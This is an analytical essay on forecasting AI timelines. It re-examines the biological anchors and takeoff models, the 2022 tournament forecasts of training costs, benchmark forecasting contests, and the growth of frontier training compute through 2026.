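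Cotra also found that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. Newer chips were about 2.5 times better for the money, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price she had used, and developers used about half of a chip's capacity rather than the third she had assumed (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4). Correcting a starting level brings the date forward by a fixed amount, which for a factor of ten is only 2.5 years at growth of 2.5× a year.

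However, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become less likely after technology shares fell. She did not report a new measurement of algorithmic progress, though a reader commented that newer data pointed to efficiency doubling every year.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute required but split AI research into tasks, which AI gradually takes over. His central estimate was that going from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute. As AI automates the remaining tasks, it adds to the research effort and progress speeds up.

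This means that algorithmic progress in Davidson's model depends on research effort, where Cotra had set it directly:

yearly gain in efficiency = (yearly growth in research inputs)^1.25.

At his original setting of 18% annual growth in inputs, efficiency rises about 23% a year. For efficiency to triple each year, inputs would have to grow 2.4× a year. Scott Alexander (2026) estimates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Davidson's changes move the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043.

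### Scoring the inputs

Alexander, a blogger who had written about Cotra's report in 2022, used later data from Epoch AI to find out why the forecast dates were so late. His comparison came from John Crox, who had rescored Davidson's model in 2025. Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected it to add about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200%, or 3.0× a year.

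Cotra forecast physical compute up to 2025 very well. Her $1 billion run required spending to double every six months from 2020, or grow 4× a year. Combined with the falling price of compute, that implies 5.3× annual growth in training compute, close to the measured rate of about 5× since 2020. Her figure of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 also matches Epoch AI's trend from GPT-3 at the start of that year. This was partly luck, because she had overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute it would buy by similar factors. At her corrected price, a run of that size would cost only about $105 million.

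Her rates for the years after 2025 look much less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been rising 3.5× a year, while she had spending growth slowing to 1.32× a year. If the recent rate continued for five years, spending would grow about 525-fold, against 4-fold in her model. Her price trend was closer, at 1.32× a year against a measured 1.49×. Alexander's verdict that spending was close is therefore fair for the scale-up she expected before 2025, but not for the slower growth she assumed from then to 2050.

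The published totals for effective compute do not agree with each other, so it matters which ones go into the comparison.

| Rates | Training compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs from 2025 | 1.7× | 1.2–1.4× | 2.1–2.5× | 43–90× |
| Davidson's original settings | about 2× | 1.2× | 2.5× | 98× |
| Alexander's total for both models | not given | 1.3× | 3.6× | 600× |
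| Epoch AI's data, as Alexander uses them | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 140,000× |
| Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them | about 4× | about 3× | about 12× | 250,000× |

Alexander's and Crox's figures for the measured rate differ slightly, and only because they use different growth rates for physical compute. Alexander multiplied 3.6× a year by 3.0× to get 10.8×, while Crox multiplied 4× to 5× a year by the same 3.0× and rounded the product to about 12×. With Epoch AI's current figure of 5× a year for training compute since 2020, the product would be 15×.

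Alexander and Crox disagree about the old models, probably because Alexander made a mistake. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6× a year, but he gives the same figure for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured. If algorithms improve 1.3× a year, training compute would have to grow 2.8× a year to reach that total, and Cotra's long-run inputs give only 1.7×. Crox's figure of 2.5× matches the settings of the original models.

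On Alexander's figures, the old forecast's growth rate of 3.6× a year gives a 600-fold increase over five years, compared with 140,000-fold at the 10.7× rate in the data, so the forecast is about 230 times too low. With 2.5× as the old rate, it is about 1,400 times too low. The choice of old rate also changes the share of the error that comes from algorithmic progress. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3× to 3.0× a year adds 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, which is 77% of the gap between 3.6× and 10.7× but only 58% of the gap between 2.5× and 10.7×. Algorithmic progress was the largest error either way, but the forecast's slow growth in physical compute contributed more than Alexander suggests.

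With growth of 10.7× a year, the medium-horizon anchor is 7.7 years from 2025, compared with 19.8 years at 2.5×. The choice of anchor also matters less with faster growth, because the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors shrinks from 33 years at 2.5× to 13 years at 10.7×.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but that result depends on two changes Crox made. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That cut alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and an average of about 2030 over three scenarios. The better growth data therefore account for only part of the correction, and a rough guess about what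 AI could do in 2024 accounts for at least as much.

### How six image classifiers set the rate

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and recorded the compute used. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six classifiers, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

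That is a gain of 1.7× a year, already well below 3.0×, and Cotra then assumed an even slower rate. She argued that many researchers had worked directly on a simple, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that did not yet exist. Progress might also depend on solving several separate problems, such as vision and motor control. She added that some readers would reasonably assume a faster rate instead.

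Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of Cotra's error in the yearly rate came from the image classifiers and 30% from her adjustment. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unadjusted, effective compute would have grown 2.9× a year and the medium-horizon anchor would have been about 17 years from 2025, still much too late.

The usual explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy had become easy to reach. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the ways to reduce compute on easy tasks, but they can still improve a lot at the frontier.

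Some methods also reduce compute by a larger factor at larger scales. Suppose that six years of new methods cut the compute for a task that used to need 10¹⁸ FLOP by a factor of 10, and that this factor grows tenfold for every thousandfold increase in the size of the task. A task that used to need 10²⁴ FLOP would then need 1,000 times less. The same methods would give progress of 1.5× a year on the small task and 3.2× a year on the large one. These numbers are illustrative, but AlexNet did use about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and frontier models now use hundreds of millions of times more. A reader of Cotra's 2022 post pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had themselves found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems.

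| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4× | 2.7–5.7× |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5× | 100× |
| Epoch AI's rate in the 2025 and 2026 rescorings | 7.6 months | 3.0× | 240× |

Hadshar reports the 2022 estimate. The estimated rate has risen over time and may still change. Crox used 3× a year but allowed that the training methods behind reasoning models might have raised the rate to 10× or more. At 10×, the gain over five years would be 100,000×, about 400 times the gain at 3×.

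Multiplying training compute by a single algorithmic gain also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. If it grows with scale, part of the measured progress in algorithms came from training larger models. A slowdown in physical compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecaster who extended the two trends separately would count some of the growth twice. Cotra underestimated growth, but correcting her error by extending 10.7× for another decade risks this double counting.

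### Paradigm shifts and the limits of averaging

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, attacked the whole method. He imagined a debate with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that supercomputers would match it around 2010, leading to human-level AI at that time. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Its arrival also depended on how well people understood how to build it and how much computing they would need at that level of understanding. In Yudkowsky's view, ignorance of either one was enough to spoil the forecast.

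Yudkowsky also argued that a paradigm shift, such as the arrival of deep learning, does not behave like a steady gain in efficiency. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates the point by applying the steady-gain view to the past. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since the years before deep learning, researchers could have matched any 2021 result by running the old methods on 50 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky thought this absurd. The 44-fold gain on AlexNet's task has the same weakness, since it measures how much less computing power an old result now takes, not how much the old methods would have needed for a new one.

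Alexander replied in 2026 that no new paradigm had overturned the forecast. Growth in compute and measured performance had stayed fairly regular, and he thought the main change since 2020, using more compute while a model answers, was too small to explain Cotra's error. But he accepted another part of Yudkowsky's case, that people would look for a faster route if deep learning seemed likely to take until the 2050s. By that reasoning, transformative AI would come early whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something replaced it.

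*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that inference-time compute was the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant because it changed how performance grows with compute. A reader replied that inference-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, and that its effect is small next to the many orders of magnitude gained in training. The evidence here does not settle the dispute. Yudkowsky's claim about missing knowledge has held up better than his claim about paradigms, since Cotra, like Moravec, forecast the hardware fairly well but misjudged progress in methods.

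The same post objects to averaging the anchors. Multiplying several rough guesses can work because their errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the typical error in the product is only about fivefold. But this fails when an input has nothing to do with the answer, and the post says the evolution anchor is such an input because most of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. The table of anchors supports him on the median, because that anchor is near the middle.

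Errors in growth rates distort the forecast more than errors in the anchors. If a forecast assumes that algorithms improve 1.3× a year and they improve 3.0×, it will be about 18 million times too low after twenty years. Cotra's long-run rates for spending and price were also too low.

### A model that depends on a few inputs

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's length hid how much depended on one or two numbers. He thought the most important was the assumption that Moore's law would continue, because if computing keeps getting cheaper, almost any compute requirement eventually becomes affordable. He mentioned in passing that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander concludes that Nostalgebraist was right about the model's structure but wrong about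 which input mattered.

If effective compute is growing 2.5× a year, the waiting-time formula implies that adding 0.1 OOM to yearly growth brings the medium-horizon anchor four years closer, as does lowering the compute requirement by 1.6 OOM. Cotra's uncertainty about the requirement was far larger than 1.6 OOM. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution covers more than 20 OOM and argues that the report should therefore reduce anyone's uncertainty only a little. Alexander says the differences between anchors matter little compared with algorithmic progress, but Crox's results suggest otherwise, since his lower requirement moved the date by eight years and his faster growth by only about six.

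The inputs Cotra treated as less important could also push the date later. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less spending and more expensive hardware than Cotra did, and with their forecasts her model gives a median of about 2090. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model has a similar structure but uses newer data and estimates the compute requirement from the measured performance of language models. With its default inputs, it gave a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

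Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised Cotra for using a wide distribution for the compute required but fixed values for the fall in prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. He said this made the model overconfident, and wanted distributions that could change over time. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he wrote two years later with more data. Alexander agrees with Hobbhahn, noting that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people now expect, and thinks a formal test of each uncertain input would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

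Such a test would have helped only if the range had been wide enough. Cotra cited halving times of 13 to 36 months, or gains of 1.3× to 1.9× a year. At the fastest of these rates, the medium-horizon anchor is about 15 years from 2025, compared with about 11 years at 3.0× a year. Her range left out the faster gains Hernandez and Brown had found for language and game-playing systems. Hobbhahn's method would have widened her forecast and shown which input needed more research, but how much it widened the forecast would have depended on whether she included those faster gains.

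In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the report but still finds its method useful for the more modest purpose of setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force route, so the year it becomes affordable is a loose upper limit on the arrival date, and an earlier arrival would not contradict it. But Cotra also published a median and probabilities for particular years, and those depend on growth rates that turned out much too low.

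## The 2022 tournament forecasts of the largest training run

The superforecasts that pushed the median of Cotra's model back to about 2090 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on one of these threats or on existential risk in general. They also forecast the cost of the largest AI training run. Their figures for 2024 were several times too low, and by 2025 one developer had probably spent more on a single run than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend by 2050.

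### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's reasoning before finalising their answers. Each team also wrote a summary of its arguments, which explains much of the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each quantity, participants gave a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the organisers took the group's median answer at each percentile.

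The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), they instead rewarded accurate forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded other participants, and correct guesses of what other people would answer. This last method, reciprocal scoring, had worked in earlier experiments. But on a question like training costs, it gives a forecaster who privately expects something unusual a reason to stay near the consensus.

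Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterwards that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thin. Many of the superforecasters he talked to suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

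### What the forecasters expected

Participants forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, including experiments that developers kept private. For 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The samples were small, with about 32 superforecasters and at most 21 experts answering the computing questions. Only five to seven of those experts specialised in AI.

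Hadshar inferred a growth rate from the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050, which are 26 years apart:

doubling time = 26 × log 2 ÷ log(2050 median ÷ 2024 median) = 8.4 years.

This is growth of 8.6% a year, which implies a median of about $300 million for 2050. The calculation uses only the first and last dates, so it can't show whether the forecasters expected faster growth at the start.

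Discussion did not make the experts more accurate on this question. They started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts' final forecast was less accurate than their first, though still more accurate than the superforecasters'.

Two other questions covered the price of computing and the efficiency of training, so Hadshar could compare the superforecasters' answers to all three questions with the inputs to Cotra's model.

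| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run (Cotra for 2025, superforecasters for 2024) | $1 billion | $35 million | $10–70 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7–11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar (same dates, Cotra's 2022 figure) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years |
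| Compute needed for a task halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5–3.4 years |

The growth of spending affected the date from Cotra's model the most. Even with her ceiling of 1% of GDP, her assumptions allow a training run by 2050 to cost a few hundred billion dollars, roughly a thousand times the superforecasters' median.

Part of the gap in hardware prices arose because the tournament question used a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. Some of it was error. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used out-of-date prices, many from an old Wikipedia article, and so had predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

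The superforecasters expected faster progress in training efficiency than Cotra did. The question used Hernandez and Brown's image-classification measure, which had shown a 44-fold gain. One team extended that gain at the same pace and got a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. The group's median forecast was only slightly slower than the published trend. So these forecasters were willing to extrapolate an exponential trend when the question included one, but the spending question did not, and most of them started from current costs.

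### How far off they were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives results for many of the tournament's questions but none for the three on computing. But outside estimates of training costs are good enough to judge the spending forecast, because it was off by much more than the estimates differ from each other.

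OpenAI had probably spent more than $35 million on a single training run before the tournament closed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, and a leak reported by Astral Codex Ten put the cost at $63 million. The participants could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

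Costs then kept rising. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost an estimated $500 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, also finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. At the superforecasters' rate of growth, the cost of the largest run would rise from $35 million in 2024 to $500 million in about 2056. Their forecast was too low even if they expected faster growth at the start, because their median for 2050 was well below $500 million.

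| Forecast | Year made | Amount | Compared with $500 million in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for end of 2024 | 2022 | $35 million | 14× too low |
| Experts, for end of 2024 | 2022 | $60 million | 8× too low |
| Cotra's conservative figure, for 2025 | 2020 | $300 million | 1.7× too low |
| Cotra's main figure, for 2025 | 2020 | $1 billion | 2× too high |

Comparing the tournament's forecasts with Grok 4 slightly overstates their error, because they were for the end of 2024, half a year before Grok 4. If costs rose steadily from GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $340 million, nearly ten times the superforecasters' median forecast and nearly six times the experts'.

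On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the superforecasters' error for 2024 came from their starting point and the other 30% from underestimating growth. They believed that the largest runs cost about $10 million and multiplied this by 3.5. If they had known about GPT-4 and applied the same multiplier to $50 million, they would have answered $175 million, about half the interpolated figure. For 2050 the 70/30 split is probably reversed, because an error in the growth rate compounds over 26 years.

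Their range was also too narrow. The low end, $10 million, amounts to no growth, and the high end was only twice the median. With the yearly noise of 0.3 OOM used earlier and twelve years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 90% range with a top of about six times the median, or $220 million, which would still have been slightly too low.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* shows how much a few months of news could improve a forecast. Its author, who already had the GPT-4 estimate, expected both Cotra and the tournament to be wrong, and the tournament to be "much more wrong". The post's forecast for 2025 was $650 million, the midpoint of Cotra's two figures. The author called this choice "somewhat arbitrary", but the figure was only 30% above Grok 4's estimated cost.

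### The reasons they gave

According to the teams' written summaries, which Hadshar quotes at length, people with low forecasts took present costs and applied what one team called a "modest multiplier". People with high forecasts considered how much a company or government could afford and assumed, as Cotra had, that spending would rise towards that amount.

One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for several years, and that AlphaZero and PaLM, Google's language model of April 2022, cost about the same. This fairly described the public record, but the team was measuring growth from the board-game programs of 2017, which were outliers. The cost of the largest language models roughly doubled from GPT-3 in 2020 to PaLM in 2022.

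Better evidence on growth was already available from Sevilla and colleagues, who had published two doubling times for training compute early in 2022, 5.7 months for all notable models and 9.9 months for the largest. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, training costs would grow about 3.3× a year at the faster rate and 1.75× at the slower one. Starting from $10 million in April 2022, the slower rate gives about $45 million at the end of 2024 and the faster one about $240 million. The superforecasters' $35 million was a little below the lower of these extrapolations, which makes it cautious but not absurd.

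**The trend could not last.** Another team cited AI Impacts' calculation that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. This ruled out the OpenAI trend, which the same team noticed had already failed because a run on trend in 2021 should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. But it did not justify forecasting near-stagnation. Even if costs had been $35 million at the end of 2024 and then grown 1.75× a year, they would not have reached Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company until about 2036. The forecasters were right that growth had to slow before 2050, but they expected it to slow about a decade before money became a serious limit.

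**Funding was tightening.** Technology shares had fallen in 2022, and companies such as Meta and Google were cutting costs. Cotra also thought this made a billion-dollar run less likely, so it was reasonable to consider. But it mattered less for a $35 million run, which would have taken less than 0.2% of Amazon's or Google's yearly research budget.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result indicated that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team concluded that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", which was a reasonable inference given how little good text seemed to be left. The team also concluded that developers would use less compute in the near term, but this confused the size of a model with the compute needed to train it. Chinchilla showed how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data, and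 a developer with more compute could still use it by increasing both. A forecaster on another team agreed that text might run short but wasn't sure the limit would last, because other kinds of data, such as video, could keep growing.

Several teams also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to limit the cost of a run, and perhaps reduce it after 2030, but developers have mostly used such savings to train larger models. One forecaster argued that runs longer than a few months are unwise, and that this might cap their cost. The premise was sound, but a developer can spend more within those months by using more chips.

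The summaries also include one team's argument that very fast growth tends to revert to the mean, though the team was writing about training efficiency, not spending. This is a good rule for a rate estimated from a few lucky years, but on its own it doesn't predict when growth will slow. The same team acknowledged that the fast rate could continue because the technology was still young.

Some participants did foresee what happened next. They wrote that rivals with "deep pockets" were competing to sell AI, and that developers would spend more once AI began to earn money. The median forecasts did not reflect these arguments.

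A survey at the end of the tournament gives another reason not to rely heavily on its long-range numbers. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. An event can't be less likely when it has thirty more years to happen, so at least some of these answers depended on the wording of the question or how much thought people gave it.

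### The scores on questions that resolved

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that probably counts each date separately. Four of the 38 covered AI performance. These included questions about MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and QuALITY, which tests whether a model understands long passages of text. Another asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

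| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The same improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they amount to one or two surprises, and a fair estimate of the experts' advantage is a factor of two to four for each. Treating the four outcomes as independent would overstate that advantage, because it would imply that the experts gave the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

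The advantage does not extend beyond AI. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. Forecasts of climate technology help to explain this, because superforecasters came closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

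In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI results therefore don't show that experts have better judgement about technology in general. Experts may expect more progress in the fields they work in, and AI happened to be the field that made more.

The Institute also compared everyone's forecasts with two mechanical ones, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either, although they were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and none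 that they beat trend extrapolation.

This result makes the mechanical forecasts look somewhat better than they are. Many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and on those it is hard to do better than assuming that things will continue as before. For training costs, the two baselines would have given very different forecasts. Assuming no change would have given $10 million, which the superforecasters easily beat with $35 million. Extrapolating the trends of early 2022 would have given $45 million to $240 million, and even the low end of that range was closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' figure.

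The Institute had hoped to use accuracy on these questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. But it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results so far do little to show whose estimates are right.

### Metaculus on cost and compute

A different crowd did much better on training costs, though it had the advantage of later information. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them. In its question about the cost of the most expensive training run, the answer for the first date was $178 million. The crowd's median was $128 million, which was 28% too low, but the middle half of its distribution, from $60 million to $214 million, included the outcome.

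Metaculus opened this question on 19 June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, so its forecasters knew that costs had risen above $10 million. That knowledge is enough to explain most of the gap between $35 million and $128 million, so the comparison is not good evidence that the Metaculus crowd, which had only 25 forecasters, was more skilful. Still, the Metaculus forecasters expected very different growth from the superforecasters. Their medians for the next two dates, both no later than 2030, were $379 million and $873 million, each more than double the figure before it.

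Metaculus forecasters sometimes guessed too high. Their median forecast for the largest amount of compute used in one training run was about 17,000 petaflop/s-days for the question's first date. The question resolved at 13,500, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the forecast was a quarter too high. It resolved at 31,700 for the second date, and GPT-4 then used around seven times that. A forecaster who had scored well on the first two dates would have had little warning of the jump.

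### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, a year before the XPT, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on AI progress from Hypermind, a forecasting platform that pays for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over four years. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested how well models recognize actions in videos and how well they classify images altered to fool them.

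Steinhardt scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH in June 2022 was 50.3%. According to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, models had scored about 5% the year before, and the crowd's forecast for 2022 was 12.7%. On MMLU, the crowd expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the score reached 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tails of the forecast distributions. But progress on the altered images was slower than forecast, which worried Steinhardt because he regarded that benchmark as a measure of safety.

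Forecasters could hardly extrapolate a trend for MATH, because the benchmark was only a few months old. A forecast of no change would have been even less accurate than the crowd's. The crowd was also not unusually cautious for the field, since Steinhardt and at least one entrant had thought its MATH forecast for 2025 was too optimistic. The same entrant wanted to submit wider distributions but could not work out how to add a longer upper tail in Hypermind's interface, so the interface may have caused some of the overconfidence.

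In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalled that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. After the first round, he began registering his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU alongside the crowd's. By 2023, GPT-4 had raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, up another 18 points in a year.

The XPT was still running when the June 2022 results came in, and its participants had four more months to revise their answers. The superforecasters nevertheless gave the later MATH outcome a probability of 9.3% and the MMLU outcome 7.2%.

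## Training-run size after GPT-4, 2023 to 2026

Extending growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 predicted GPT-4's training compute well, but it has predicted the largest runs since less well. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used a little under 10²⁷. That is about 45 times as much in three and a half years, or 3.0× a year. Most of the shortfall from the earlier trend arose after July 2025 and depends on two uncertain estimates, so it is too early to call it a trend break. The computing power available to leading developers has kept growing about as fast as before, but they have been putting a smaller share of it into any one run.

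### The largest runs in order

The last column shows what each model would have used if training compute had grown 5× a year from GPT-4.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | 5× a year from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | over 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
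| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is inferred from hardware. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, reasoned that OpenAI had access to a single cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips in 2024, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. GPT-4.5 was probably the result of such a training run. Dean wrote the forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within two years.

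Estimates for xAI are no more certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers credited the company with a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, a claim the article treats as dubious, while others put the figure closer to 10²⁶. The usual estimate for Grok 4 is between the two.

For Astra, the New York Times gave a figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations in October 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*. The newspaper used Epoch AI's estimates. It gave 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018, and Parekh puts the increase since then at fifty million times, which makes Astra's figure about 9 × 10²⁶. What OpenAI has said about the hardware fits this. The company told reporters that Astra was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says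 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were NVIDIA Blackwell chips, which perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran at 40% of capacity for 100 days, the total is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A trend line that starts at Grok 4 instead of GPT-4 reaches 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, 3.5 times Astra's compute. The record for training compute grew 4.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 and only 1.7× a year from Grok 4 to Astra, but a single new model is weak evidence that the trend has changed. With the yearly noise of 0.3 OOM used earlier and six past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a standard error of 0.35 OOM for a forecast fourteen months ahead. Astra fell 0.55 OOM below the trend line, or 1.6 standard errors, which could easily happen with no change in the underlying growth rate.

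The bend also depends on the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which is disputed. If Grok 4 used 10²⁶ FLOP, training compute grew 6.8× a year between it and Astra, faster than the old trend. If it used 10²⁷, Astra used slightly less compute than Grok 4 despite being released fourteen months later.

Other developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to tell. At least one had the hardware to do so. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40% utilization, it could finish a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the trend implies for November 2026, in just over 80 days. OpenAI may soon be able to do the same. PC Gamer (2026) reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of plans to bring online four times as much hardware as Astra used. With the same training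 time, that hardware would allow a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

Earlier whole-numbered GPT models each used around 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

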